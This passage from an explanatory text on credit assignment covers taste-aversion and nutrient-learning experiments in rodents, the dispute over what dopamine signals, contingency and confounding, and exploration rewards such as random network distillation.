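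Redistribution has the same limitation, because the proof that it is safe shows only that it preserves the best policies for the reward the agent already has. If that reward scores the broken dock as highly as the working one, the redistributed reward will too. Similarly, if the answer stored for a training question is wrong, TRACE will reward searches that make the wrong answer more likely and penalise those that make it less likely. To discover that the dock is broken, the robot would need some other measurement, such as how far it can drive after docking.

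## How do animals connect a food with effects they feel much later?

An animal that eats a bad berry may not feel ill until three hours later, after it has moved around, drunk, groomed itself and perhaps eaten several other things. An eligibility trace would either fade long before then or give the berry less credit than anything the animal did afterwards. Yet animals often learn to avoid the food that made them ill, even after a single bad experience and a delay of several hours.

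### Aversions after a single meal

Researchers came across this ability when they tried to poison rats during the Second World War. According to *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse*, rats rarely ate enough of an unfamiliar bait to die, and they refused the same bait afterwards. When Rzóska put the same poison in a different food, the rats readily ate it. He concluded that they had connected their illness with the food and not with the poison.

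In the 1950s, the psychologist John Garcia showed that rats also avoid saccharin if they drink it before exposure to gamma radiation, which makes them ill. *Another Example of Conditioned Taste Aversion* lists the main features of such aversions in mammals. They can form after one experience and even when illness follows long after the taste, and they form more easily with some cues than with others.

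*Classical Conditioning* retells how psychologist Martin Seligman ate filet mignon with béarnaise sauce, felt sick that night, and couldn't stand the sauce from then on. He didn't turn against the restaurant or the other guests. He still disliked the sauce after learning that the sickness was the start of flu.

### A new drink and a familiar one

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, studied how the brain links a food to effects felt later. They gave 32 mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was new to half of them. The other half had drunk it on each of the previous four days. Thirty minutes after the drink, eight mice in each half received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes symptoms like those of food poisoning, and the other eight received harmless salt water.

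Two days later, the mice could choose between Kool-Aid and plain water. Those that had fallen ill after the new flavour strongly avoided it, and still did in tests on the next two days. Those that had fallen ill after the familiar flavour still preferred it to water. Both groups had drunk the same liquid at the same interval before the same illness, so timing alone can't explain the difference.

To see which parts of the brain were involved, the researchers examined the brains of other mice an hour after they had drunk the Kool-Aid, fallen ill, or drunk it again two days later. They counted the neurons containing FOS, a protein that neurons make when they have recently been active, and found an average of about 259,000 per brain. The main comparison used 72 mice, 12 for each flavour at each stage.

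While the mice drank, the new flavour produced more activity in the amygdala and in areas that process taste and smell. The familiar flavour produced more activity in other regions, especially the lateral septum. When the researchers activated the lateral septum while mice drank a new flavour, the mice no longer learned to avoid it. Activity there may therefore help the brain treat a food as safe.

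Only one network, a group of 12 amygdala regions, responded more to the new flavour at all three stages. The difference was especially clear in the central amygdala. This suggests that flavour and illness signals meet there, but each brain was mapped only once, so the maps couldn't show whether the same neurons responded at all three stages.

### Illness reactivates the flavour

Illness signals reach the central amygdala from hindbrain cells called CGRP neurons, after a molecule they produce. Zimmerman and colleagues used light to switch these neurons on in genetically modified mice 30 minutes after the mice drank. Without lithium, the mice learned to avoid a new flavour but not a familiar one. Stimulating only the neurons' endings in the central amygdala also produced avoidance. When lithium made the mice ill, inhibiting those endings weakened the learning but didn't abolish it, probably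 because CGRP neurons also send signals elsewhere.

These signals could become linked in several ways to a drink the mouse had finished half an hour earlier. The neurons that responded to the flavour might stay active until the illness begins, or the illness might reactivate them. Or the illness might activate other neurons, which later become part of the memory.

To test these possibilities, the researchers recorded activity from 1,104 neurons or small clusters of neurons in the central amygdala of eight mice. The mice drank the new flavour from one spout and water from another. They spent the next 30 minutes in a different box, so that the original surroundings wouldn't affect the results, and then received bursts of CGRP stimulation for 45 minutes.

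About 34 percent of the neurons responded to the new flavour, compared with 11 percent for water and, in a separate experiment, 17 percent for a familiar flavour. Almost all of them became less active once the mice stopped drinking, which rules out the first explanation. Each burst of stimulation then reactivated the neurons that preferred the new flavour and had little effect on the others.

The overall activity pattern also returned. The researchers trained a computer program to tell from the recordings whether a mouse was drinking the flavour, drinking water or doing neither, and it was wrong in only 4 of 720 cases. During the stimulation, the program repeatedly detected the flavour pattern but rarely the water pattern. Lithium had the same effect in four other mice. In four mice without working CGRP neurons, lithium did not preferentially activate the flavour neurons.

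The next day, the flavour neurons that had responded most strongly to the stimulation responded more strongly to the flavour than before, while the other flavour neurons changed little. Neurons that had preferred water or had no preference showed no such link between their response to the stimulation and their later response to the flavour, which counts against the third explanation. When mice drank a new flavour repeatedly without becoming ill, their flavour neurons responded less and the overall pattern became more like the pattern for water.

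This reactivation could solve much of the credit assignment problem. The illness comes half an hour after the drink, but the brain's activity pattern for the drink returns during the illness, so a learning process that can connect only simultaneous events could link the two. The evidence that reactivation causes the learning is less direct. Switching CGRP neurons on or off affects more than the flavour neurons, and no experiment prevented only the flavour neurons from reactivating.

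### Why a new food gets the blame

Something must make the flavour neurons more responsive to illness than their neighbours, even when they are no longer active. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest an enzyme called protein kinase A, which can start a chain of chemical changes that makes neurons easier to excite. In 13 mice, the enzyme's activity in the central amygdala rose when the mice drank a new flavour but hardly changed when they drank a familiar one. Zimmerman and colleagues propose that this rise acts as a chemical eligibility trace. However, it lasted only tens of seconds, so they assume that its later effects last much longer.

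*A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* (Fleming, Pauli and colleagues, 2026) reports another candidate. The signalling chemical acetylcholine enters the central amygdala both when a mouse drinks something new and when it later feels ill. In slices of brain tissue, acetylcholine made central amygdala neurons respond more strongly to excitatory signals, and the effect lasted long enough to fit this kind of learning. Experiments that reduced or controlled its release showed that it helps mice learn the aversion. Both candidates could be involved.

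The trace in these mice mainly marks new flavours, whereas the post robot's trace marks every action. This excludes most of what happened before the illness. Suppose a new food has a 5 percent chance of making an animal ill, and a food it has often eaten safely has a 0.1 percent chance. The animal eats one new food and nine familiar ones, and one of the ten makes it ill. The chance that it was the new food is about 85 percent, even if the animal ate it first. Ignoring familiarity would give each food a 10 percent chance.

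Novelty helps less if an animal has eaten several new foods. Zimmerman and colleagues mainly compared one new flavour with water, so their results don't show how precisely illness reactivates one recent flavour rather than another.

A familiar food can also become harmful, for example by spoiling. Mice might keep eating it, just as they kept drinking familiar Kool-Aid after it was followed by illness. In these experiments the lithium caused the illness and the Kool-Aid was harmless, so the mice that avoided the Kool-Aid were wrong. Rzóska's rats made a more dangerous mistake when they ate the same poison in a different food.

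This learning is useful despite such mistakes, because an animal that wrongly avoids one safe food can usually eat something else, while one that eats a poison again may die. People's general fear of snakes is useful for the same reason.

### Flavours that come with calories

Animals also learn to prefer flavours that come with nutrients. To study this, researchers have to separate what an animal tastes from what it digests. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* describes a common method in which an animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers another into its stomach.

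Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*. Mice drank two flavoured liquids with no calories. Each lick of one sent a little glucose into the stomach, and each lick of the other sent water. Over six days of training, the mice's preference for the glucose flavour rose from 35 to 81 percent. In other mice, the researchers silenced dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain, throughout training, and the preference went from 48 to 53 percent. Silencing the same neurons didn't stop mice from learning to avoid a flavour they drank before a lithium injection, so the brain needs these neurons to learn about nutrients but not about poisons.

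Some of these dopamine neurons carry the nutrient signal to the front of the basolateral amygdala, which lies next to the central amygdala. Dopamine there began to rise within about 48 seconds of nutrients reaching the stomach and stayed high for about nine minutes after the infusion ended. The response was stronger on the left side of the brain. The infusion caused no dopamine release in the measured parts of the striatum, the region that many accounts of reward learning focus on.

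This response to sugar requires a gut sensor that detects glucose. When a drug blocked the sensor, glucose didn't trigger dopamine release at the front of the basolateral amygdala. Fructose, which doesn't activate the sensor, didn't trigger it either. The signal therefore depends on certain nutrients, not on calories in general.

Grove and colleagues tested whether dopamine there is enough for mice to learn a preference by replacing the glucose with light that stimulated the dopamine neurons' endings. Each lick of one flavour triggered a minute of intermittent stimulation after a 20-second delay. Mice came to prefer that flavour when the light reached the front of the basolateral amygdala, but not when it reached any of four other areas.

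During training, the researchers also silenced the neurons that receive this dopamine signal in some mice, and those mice didn't learn which flavour came with glucose. They still drank a familiar nutritious drink when hungry and could learn to avoid a flavour after a lithium injection, so the silencing hadn't simply removed their appetite or their ability to learn about flavours.

Many of these target neurons respond both to sweet tastes and to nutrients in the gut. During one session, their response to licking sucralose, a sweetener without calories, became weaker, while their response to sugar stayed steady. Keramati and Gutkin's theory left open whether animals learn how nourishing a taste is or are born with a fixed estimate. The weaker response to sucralose suggests that at least part of the estimate comes from experience, although it doesn't prove that the mice liked sucralose any less.

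In a pilot test by Grove and colleagues, mice did not learn to prefer a flavour when glucose followed it after a long delay. The mice had a flavoured drink for ten minutes, and the glucose infusion started only after they had stopped licking. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that nutrients might reactivate recent flavours as illness does, but this result does not support that idea. An animal may not need such reactivation in a normal meal, because its gut starts to signal the presence of nutrients while it is still eating.

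### From flavours to other actions

These mice learned from their own bodies, without a teacher, but they didn't have to discover that illness and nourishment usually come from food. The connections in their brains already favour linking these effects to flavours, so one experience can be enough. A learner that treated every sound, place and movement as an equally likely cause would need many more meals to find the real one.

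The same assumption limits what gut signals can teach. Grove and colleagues cite earlier studies in which animals learned to lick a flavoured liquid for nutrients delivered to the stomach, but not to press a lever for them. Animals also learned to prefer a place where they received such nutrients only if they could taste something there. This fits with the rats that wouldn't run down an alley for milk delivered into their stomachs. Directly stimulating the dopamine pathway taught mice to prefer a flavour, but even this didn't get them to press a lever, whereas Olds and Milner's rats worked hard for stimulation elsewhere in the brain.

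An animal could still learn in two steps to press a lever for food. First, the gut signal makes a flavour valuable. Then the flavour, which arrives soon after the lever press, rewards the pressing, a form of secondary reinforcement. Grove and colleagues similarly suggest that the amygdala pathway links nutrients to flavours, while other dopamine pathways link flavours to outside cues.

Zimmerman and colleagues concluded in a 2024 preprint that their mechanism helps the brain link "actions and outcomes". They changed this to "stimuli and outcomes" in the published version, which describes the experiment better. The mice learned to avoid a flavour, even from a bottle in a different place, but the researchers didn't test whether the mice connected their illness with anything they had done. If an animal wakes up stiff because it slept somewhere damp, there may be no flavour to link the stiffness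 to where it slept, and these experiments don't show how it could learn to sleep somewhere else.

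## How can an agent tell causing a benefit from merely preceding it?

An animal that wakes up stiff after a night somewhere damp knows only that one thing followed another. It can't tell whether the damp made it stiff until it also knows how often it wakes up stiff after sleeping somewhere dry. Psychologists measure this difference as *contingency*, the chance of an outcome after an action minus its chance without the action:

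ΔP = P(outcome after the action) − P(outcome without the action)

Suppose a rat presses a lever in ten trials, and food arrives in eight of them. In ten other trials it doesn't press the lever, and food also arrives in eight. Food usually follows a press, but the contingency is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the lever does nothing.

| | Food after a press | Food without a press | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
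| Lever has no effect | 8 in 10 | 8 in 10 | 0 |
| Lever often brings food | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 0.6 |
| Lever sometimes prevents food | 5 in 10 | 8 in 10 | −0.3 |

A rat that remembers only what happens after a press can't tell the first two levers apart. An eligibility trace doesn't distinguish them either. The rat also needs to learn what happens when it doesn't press, so it has to leave the lever alone in some trials.

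*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a sound often came just before an electric shock. Animals learned to freeze at the sound, but not if shocks were just as frequent without it. The psychologist Robert Rescorla concluded that learning depends on contingency, not just on two events occurring close together.

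Outside the laboratory, events aren't divided into trials, so it is hard to count the times an animal did not act. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* avoids this problem by comparing the rate at which food arrives during a tone with the rate over the whole session. If the two rates are equal, the tone gives no information about food.

### Skinner's pigeons

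In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper within reach for five seconds at regular intervals, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly about them. One turned counter-clockwise. The birds typically repeated their habits five or six times in 15 seconds.

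Skinner called this a sort of superstition because the bird behaves as if its actions produced the food (reprinted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 40*, 2024). He thought the food strengthened whatever the bird happened to be doing when the hopper arrived, so the bird did it more often and was more likely to be doing it at the next delivery. A bird that turns five times between deliveries never sees what happens when it doesn't turn, so it has no evidence against its habit.

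Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the study and recorded what pigeons did at each point between deliveries. The birds settled into a regular sequence, with various activities early in the interval and a different response, usually pecking, shortly before the food. In one bird, another response at first came closest in time to the food, but pecking at the wall around the hopper abruptly replaced it and remained the main response before food for the next 29 sessions. The other five birds made similar changes.

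Steele (2019) points out in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)* that this contradicts Skinner's explanation. If food strengthens whatever comes just before it, the first response should have become stronger. Instead, a response that the bird had rarely made replaced it.

Accidental strengthening should also give each bird a different habit. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) ran eight experiments to settle the disagreement, and their pigeons, too, behaved much alike just before food. They concluded that frequent food and the features of the cage bring out behaviour that pigeons already have. Skinner disagreed. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 11* quotes him as saying he had repeated the demonstration many times, often in lectures, and that the form of each ritual was unpredictable.

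If the later studies are right, the pigeons weren't mistaken about what caused their food. A hungry pigeon may peck near a hopper simply because food is due. Skinner's later work shows that pigeons can detect a loss of contingency, at least between a signal and food. Epstein and Skinner (1980), in *Resurgence of responding after the cessation of response-independent reinforcement*, trained pigeons with a moving dot that appeared before food, and the birds pecked at it rapidly. When the dot and the food were no longer correlated, pecking fell almost to zero. When the food then stopped altogether, the birds pecked at the dot again, nearly 200 times a minute, so they had evidently not forgotten what they had learned.

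### When something else causes both

Even a large contingency can be misleading. Suppose the post robot beeps whenever its motion sensor detects someone in the lobby, but its learning program doesn't receive the sensor's readings. A receptionist works there every other day and moves the cleaners' trolley away from the charger. When the receptionist is in, the robot beeps on 9 days in 10, and the charger is free equally often. Both figures drop to 1 in 10 when the receptionist is out.

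Over 200 days, the robot beeps on 100 and finds the charger free on 82 of those. On the 100 silent days, it finds the charger free on only 18. The contingency is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, higher than for the lever that often brings food, even though beeping doesn't free the charger. The receptionist causes both the beeping and the free charger, which statisticians call *confounding*.

If the program could detect whether the receptionist was in, it could compare days with and without a beep while holding the receptionist's presence constant. The charger is free on 90 percent of days when the receptionist is in and 10 percent of days when the receptionist is out, whether or not the robot beeps. But this method works only if the program can already identify which other factors to measure.

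A coin toss works without that knowledge. If the robot beeps on heads and stays silent on tails, the receptionist no longer affects whether it beeps. The receptionist will be in on about half of the beeping days and half of the silent days, so the charger will be free on about 50 percent of each. The contingency therefore drops to about 0. The coin also balances every other condition that existed before the toss, including those nobody thought of. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random for the same reason.

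Choosing actions at random is slow and can be dangerous. With 100 days of each kind, luck alone typically produces a difference of about 7 percentage points, and reducing this to 0.7 points takes 100 times as many days. The robot must also keep taking the worse action half the time, so this is a poor way to learn about actions that could do serious harm, such as eating poisonous berries.

Many learning agents already make some random choices to explore, as the CAA did, and these choices can also serve as experiments. An agent avoids this kind of confounding if its actions depend only on chance and on information that its learning program takes into account. The beeping misled the robot because the beep depended on a sensor that the program couldn't read.

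### Separating an action's effect from luck

In reinforcement learning, the usual correction is to subtract a *baseline*, the reward that the agent expected before it acted. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the value of the situation itself, then the *advantage* of the action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

For the useless lever, both values are 0.8, so the advantage is 0. Qian and colleagues note that the temporal-difference error estimates this advantage. They add that the advantage matches a standard definition of an action's causal effect if the agent can observe everything relevant and nothing confounds the comparison.

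The advantage can still differ from the contingency, because V(s) depends on what the agent usually does. The lever brings food in 8 trials out of 10 when the rat presses and in 2 when it doesn't. If the rat presses half the time, V is 0.5 and the advantage of pressing is 0.3. If it always presses, V rises to 0.8 and the advantage falls to 0, although the lever works as well as before. An advantage of 0 may mean only that the agent already takes the best action.

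Subtracting a baseline also leaves the credit from each run heavily dependent on luck. The robot from the earlier example picks up its keycard in one run out of five and earns 50 points with it and none without it, or 10 on average. If it also flashes its lamp at random in one run out of five, with no effect, subtracting the baseline gives the flash 50 − 10 = +40 points in a successful run and 0 − 10 = −10 in a failed one. These credits average out to 0 over many runs, but after 100 flashes the robot's estimate will typically still be wrong by 2 points.

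*Hindsight credit* reduces this noise by starting from the outcome. The robot asks how much more common an action was in runs that ended at the charger than in runs generally. It divides the first share by the second and subtracts 1:

| Action | Share of all runs | Share of successful runs | Ratio minus 1 | Credit (× 10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the card | 20% | 100% | 4 | +40 |
| Leave the card | 80% | 0% | −1 | −10 |
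| Flash the lamp | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the ratio times the robot's average reward. The card gets the same credit as it would from subtracting a baseline over many runs. But once the robot knows the shares, the flash gets no credit even in a successful run.

The ratio is also *counterfactual*, meaning that it compares the action with what would have happened otherwise. By Bayes' rule, it equals the chance of success after the action divided by the usual chance of success. Taking the card makes success five times as likely as it would be if the robot had behaved as usual.

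The robot has to choose carefully how to describe the outcome. Suppose the description includes a counter that records lamp flashes. Every run that ends with "at the charger, counter up by one" must have included a flash, so the ratio for flashing is 5 and the flash gets credit. In successful runs without a flash, the ratio is 0 and flashing gets blame. The credit and blame cancel out on average, but they make the estimates noisy again. Counterfactual contribution methods avoid this by describing the outcome only by what earned the reward, which here is reaching the charger.

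The robot must also estimate these shares from experience. If it has succeeded only twice and flashed its lamp in one of those runs, flashing will seem to make success 2.5 times as likely. More runs will correct this error but not confounding. In the receptionist example, the robot beeped on 82 percent of days with a free charger and on 50 percent of all days, so beeping would get undeserved credit however long the robot kept counting.

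### Does dopamine look forwards or backwards?

Neuroscientists disagree about which of these calculations the brain uses. In the dominant theory, dopamine carries a temporal-difference error, so it reflects a change in how much reward the animal expects. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that the brain instead looks back from a reward to find what came before it.

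The forward and backward associations can differ greatly. If a tone precedes every reward but only one tone in ten is followed by a reward, the forward association is 10 percent and the backward one is 100 percent. Looking back may also take less work, because an animal meets many more sights and sounds than rewards. The animal can wait until something important happens and then search its memory.

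The model has an unwieldy name, adjusted net contingency for causal relations, or ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"). It works roughly as follows:

1. The animal keeps a fading memory trace of each recent cue.
2. When a reward arrives, it compares the cue's trace with its usual level. A higher trace means that the cue precedes rewards more often than chance would explain.
3. It converts this backward association into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the frequency of rewards and dividing by the frequency of the cue.
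4. Dopamine signals whether an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes. Rewards qualify, and so do cues that seem to cause rewards.

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the two theories make different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. In the first test, eight mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The first drops were the least expected, so a prediction error should start high and then decline slightly. The backward model predicts a rise, because the animal starts with no memory of past rewards. The dopamine response rose in all eight mice. They licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't need time to learn to like sugar.

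Another test used a brief tone that was always followed by sugar three seconds later. Sometimes a second tone sounded before the first sugar arrived. Standard temporal-difference models treat the second tone as the start of a new trial and predict a dip in dopamine, since the sugar now seems further away. The mice's dopamine rose less than usual but didn't dip. In a third test, the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons between the second of two cues and the reward. The standard models predicted that the mice wouldn't learn, but all the mice did.

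These results are evidence against the versions of temporal-difference learning that Jeong and colleagues tested. The theory's predictions depend on which situations, or *states*, an animal distinguishes, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not rule out every possible set of states.

### Free food for rats

Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, tested the backward model in rats. Each of two 20-second sounds led to its own food, a grain pellet or sugar water, half the time. The researchers then also gave one of the foods between sounds, at the same average rate as during its sound. Each sound still led to its food as often as before, but the sound paired with the extra food no longer signalled much change in how often that food came.

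The 35 rats came to check the food port less during that sound than during the other. Dopamine responses to that sound were also smaller, both in recordings of dopamine neurons in 13 rats and in measurements of dopamine release in 14 others. A simple temporal-difference model has trouble explaining this difference between the sounds. In that model, free food makes the time between sounds more valuable, which should reduce the effect of both sounds equally. Simulations of the backward model reproduced most of the results.

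The researchers also switched off dopamine neurons in ten rats whenever free food arrived. These rats still lost interest in the affected sound, as did nine control rats. In another experiment, rats received direct stimulation of dopamine neurons instead of food after a cue, and some also received it at random times between cues. The extra stimulation didn't change the main measure, how fast the rats moved their heads. The researchers then compared 135 measures of posture and movement and found a difference in three closely related ones. They scored the videos by hand and found that rats given the extra stimulation turned in circles less. This is weaker evidence than a difference in the main measure would have been.

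Vijay Namboodiri supervised the 2022 study and co-authored this one, so the two are not fully independent.

### Extra water, with and without a warning

Qian and colleagues, from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard and its collaborators, set out to separate the theories with a control that earlier tests lacked. They trained 30 thirsty mice for five sessions. In 40 percent of trials, the mice smelled odour A and got water three times out of four. In 20 percent they smelled odour B and got nothing. The other 40 percent were blank. For the next five sessions, two of the three groups also got water in three-quarters of the formerly blank trials:

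| Group | Mice | Extra water | Contingency for odour A | Licking after odour A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 6 | None | 0.75 | Unchanged |
| Uncued | 11 | Without warning | 0.25 | Fell |
| Cued | 13 | After a new odour, C | 0.25 | Unchanged |

Contingency, measured as ΔP, can't explain this result. In both groups, water now arrived in half of the trials without odour A, so ΔP fell from 0.75 to 0.25, but only the uncued group licked less. The groups differed less clearly in the dopamine recordings, which came from eight uncued and five cued mice. The dopamine response to odour A fell strongly in the uncued group. The paper's abstract describes this response as unchanged in the cued group, but the results report a smaller drop.

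Qian and colleagues explain the pattern by what a mouse expects before it smells anything. Extra water raises that expectation, so odour A adds less to it and the temporal-difference error is smaller. Uncued water raises the expectation more because it could arrive at any moment, while cued water is always at least a few seconds away.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. If immediate water is worth 1 and water a few seconds after an odour is worth 0.6, odour A is worth 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The calculation halves the value of the next trial because the mouse has to wait for it, and ignores all later trials. Just before odour A, the mouse's expectation is then 0.09 with no extra water, 0.18 with cued water and 0.24 with uncued water. Expectation therefore rises at odour A by 0.36, 0.27 and 0.21, which puts the three groups in the same order as their dopamine responses.

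The change in licking is harder to explain. In this account, the value *after* odour A is the same in all three groups, so mice that lick in proportion to that value shouldn't change how much they lick. Qian and colleagues suggest that dopamine itself may partly drive the licking.

The backward model has trouble explaining why the groups differed. In both groups, half of all the water came after odour A, so a mouse looking back from the water would find nearly the same association. The researchers tried 21,000 combinations of the model's settings, and none reproduced the difference. Small neural networks that learned to predict water from the odours and earlier water did reproduce it. The researchers' temporal-difference models could also reproduce the findings from Garr's rats. A commentary in the same journal issue, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), interpreted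 these results as support for the traditional theory.

### The replies of 2026

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) replied in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* that the mice may have treated odours A and C as similar. In the cued group, all the water came after one of these odours, which would protect a general link between odours and water. Uncued water would weaken this link as well. They point out that the Harvard mice learned to respond to odour C unusually fast, as expected if the mice were applying what they knew about A. The backward model can fit the results if this assumption is added.

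In a new test from the same paper, mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar, until they stopped licking. A second group also heard tone A without sugar, but between those trials they still got sugar after tone B. Both groups then heard both tones without sugar, and finally each tone again led to sugar half the time.

The first group started licking to tone A again within a few trials. The second group took about as long as it had the first time, and 7 of its 19 mice never relearned. In the backward model, a mouse revises its memory of what precedes sugar only when sugar arrives. The first group got no sugar, so it kept its memory of tone A. The second group continued to get sugar, but without tone A before it, which erased the link. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons during those rewards, mice relearned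 tone A quickly, as if they had kept the memory.

The neural networks that had matched the Harvard results did not reproduce this difference between the groups. According to some theories, mice form a separate memory for a period without rewards. These theories do not easily explain the results from another group, which heard tone A without sugar for five days and got sugar after tone B only on later days. These mice also relearned tone A slowly, although they had stopped licking in response to it more than two days before the tone B rewards began.

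Results from pigeons are harder to explain this way. Epstein and Skinner's birds got food that was unrelated to the dot, yet they pecked at the dot again as soon as the food stopped. If food without the dot had erased the link between the two, the birds should have had little reason to peck at the dot. The dot may still have preceded some of the food by chance. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results also differ from earlier work with pigeons.

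Timing also challenges the traditional theory. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice with a tone and sugar, leaving either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Mice needed 94 trials on average to learn with the short gap and 8.8 with the long one. The total training time was about the same, so fitting ten times as many trials into the same period didn't speed up learning. A temporal-difference model could fit each group with a different step size, but the standard theory gives no reason why step size should depend on the gap. In the backward model, how much a mouse learns from each reward depends on the time between rewards.

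An animal with a short memory trace misses early causes, while one with a long trace credits irrelevant events, as the post robot did. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* that the trace should therefore be shorter when events are frequent. In line with this, dopamine climbed steadily as a reward approached when the gaps between trials averaged about 8 seconds, but not when they averaged about 55.

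The dispute remains open. The traditional theory explains the effect of cued and uncued water once it includes the time between trials, while the backward model explains it only if mice confuse the two odours. However, the backward model better explains the erased memories and the effect of spacing. A useful test would be to repeat the Harvard experiment with a flash of light instead of odour C, since mice should find the light harder to confuse with odour A. If the cued group still kept licking after odour A, the 2026 reply would be much weaker.

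Both sides describe their work as a step towards understanding how the brain learns causes, but most of these experiments test only prediction. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* points out that much dopamine research has used simple tasks in which the experimenter fixes the chances of reward, whereas outside the laboratory outcomes depend on what the animal does. When a tone comes before sugar in the laboratory, a computer produces both, just as the receptionist was responsible for both the beeping and the free charger. If the mouse could sound the tone itself, no sugar would follow, but it could only find this out by trying.

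## What can guide an agent while benefits are still rare?

An agent finds out what its actions do by trying them, but if it tries them at random, it may never reach a benefit. Suppose the post robot passes ten junctions on the way to its charger. Each junction has four exits, and one wrong exit ruins the attempt. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of exits, and only one leads to the charger. If an attempt takes a minute, the robot will need about two years on average to dock once, or about eight years if there is an eleventh junction.

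Credit assignment can't shorten this wait, because it only divides up a reward the robot has already found. If the robot could check its choice at every junction, it would need at most four tries at each, or 40 in all.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, describe the same problem in an Atari game. The player hunts for keys and treasure in rooms full of traps. To get the first key, the player must climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen recorded a person's successful game, started their agent near the end of that recording, and moved the starting point back as the agent improved. Learning time then grows with the square of the number of moves instead of exponentially, but the method requires a person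 to play the game well first.

### Four signals that need no benefit

Without a demonstration, the agent needs a signal that changes before any benefit arrives.

*Novelty* is high in situations that the agent has rarely met. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give a common formula:

r = 1/√n(s)

where n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in situation s. The first visit to a corridor earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Counting works poorly with camera images, because two images are rarely identical, so researchers often estimate how familiar an image is from its similarity to earlier ones.

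*Prediction error* is the distance between what the agent expected to observe and what it then observed:

r = ‖o′ − f(o, a)‖²

Here f is the agent's world model, which predicts the next observation o′ from the current observation o and the action a. A robot with this reward seeks out whatever it can't yet predict.

*Learning progress* is the improvement in those predictions:

r = (expected error before the latest update) − (error now)

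*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses the logarithm of each error. A second neural network estimates how large the error would have been before the model's latest update.

*Empowerment* is how much the agent's actions determine what happens next. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, write it in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

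r = max I(A; O′)

Here, A is the action or sequence of actions, and O′ is the observation that follows. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes. A robot at a junction with exits to four different places has 2 bits of empowerment. A robot with a flat battery has 0 bits, because it stays where it is whatever it tries.

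| Signal | Link from action to signal | Link from signal to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Present: the agent can go somewhere new | Indirect: an undiscovered charger must be somewhere new, but so are many broom cupboards |
| Prediction error | Usually present: the agent can choose what to observe | Weak: missing wherever outcomes are random |
| Learning progress | Present: the agent can seek experience that improves its model | Indirect: what it learns may be useless |
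| Empowerment | Present: the agent can move to where it has more options | Partial: options help only if some of them lead to a benefit |

These signals don't fall as the robot's battery drains, although empowerment collapses once the battery is flat. An agent that needs to survive therefore has to combine them with a reward for getting what it needs.

### Random network distillation

In 2018, Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation (RND), which uses prediction error to measure novelty. It involves two neural networks. The first has random settings that never change, and it converts each game screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. Its error is low for familiar screens and high for unfamiliar ones, so it can serve as a novelty reward.

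| Player of *Montezuma's Revenge* | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Agent with the game's score only | 2,497 |
| Agent with the game's score and a reward for prediction error | 400 |
| Agent with the game's score and RND | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |

The best earlier result in their comparison was 3,700. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally completed the level.

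Burda and colleagues also trained agents that never received the game's score. They consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. In the best setting, four runs out of five reached a score of 6,700 at some point. This shows that a signal can lead an agent to a benefit that the signal doesn't measure. But the game suits the signal, because a player has to collect keys and open doors, which earn points, to see new rooms. In an office building, the same signal may lead an agent to an unfamiliar corridor with nothing in it.

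Rewarding novelty also kept the agents near danger. Once they had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agents' experience. A robot with the same reward might also linger in dangerous places, such as the top of a staircase.

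The novelty reward did little to help the agents plan far ahead either. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the last room is behind two of the doors. A player must therefore save two keys and give up the points for opening easier doors. The novelty reward for saving keys was too small to make up for those lost points, so the agents saved them only rarely, by chance.

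### The noise trap

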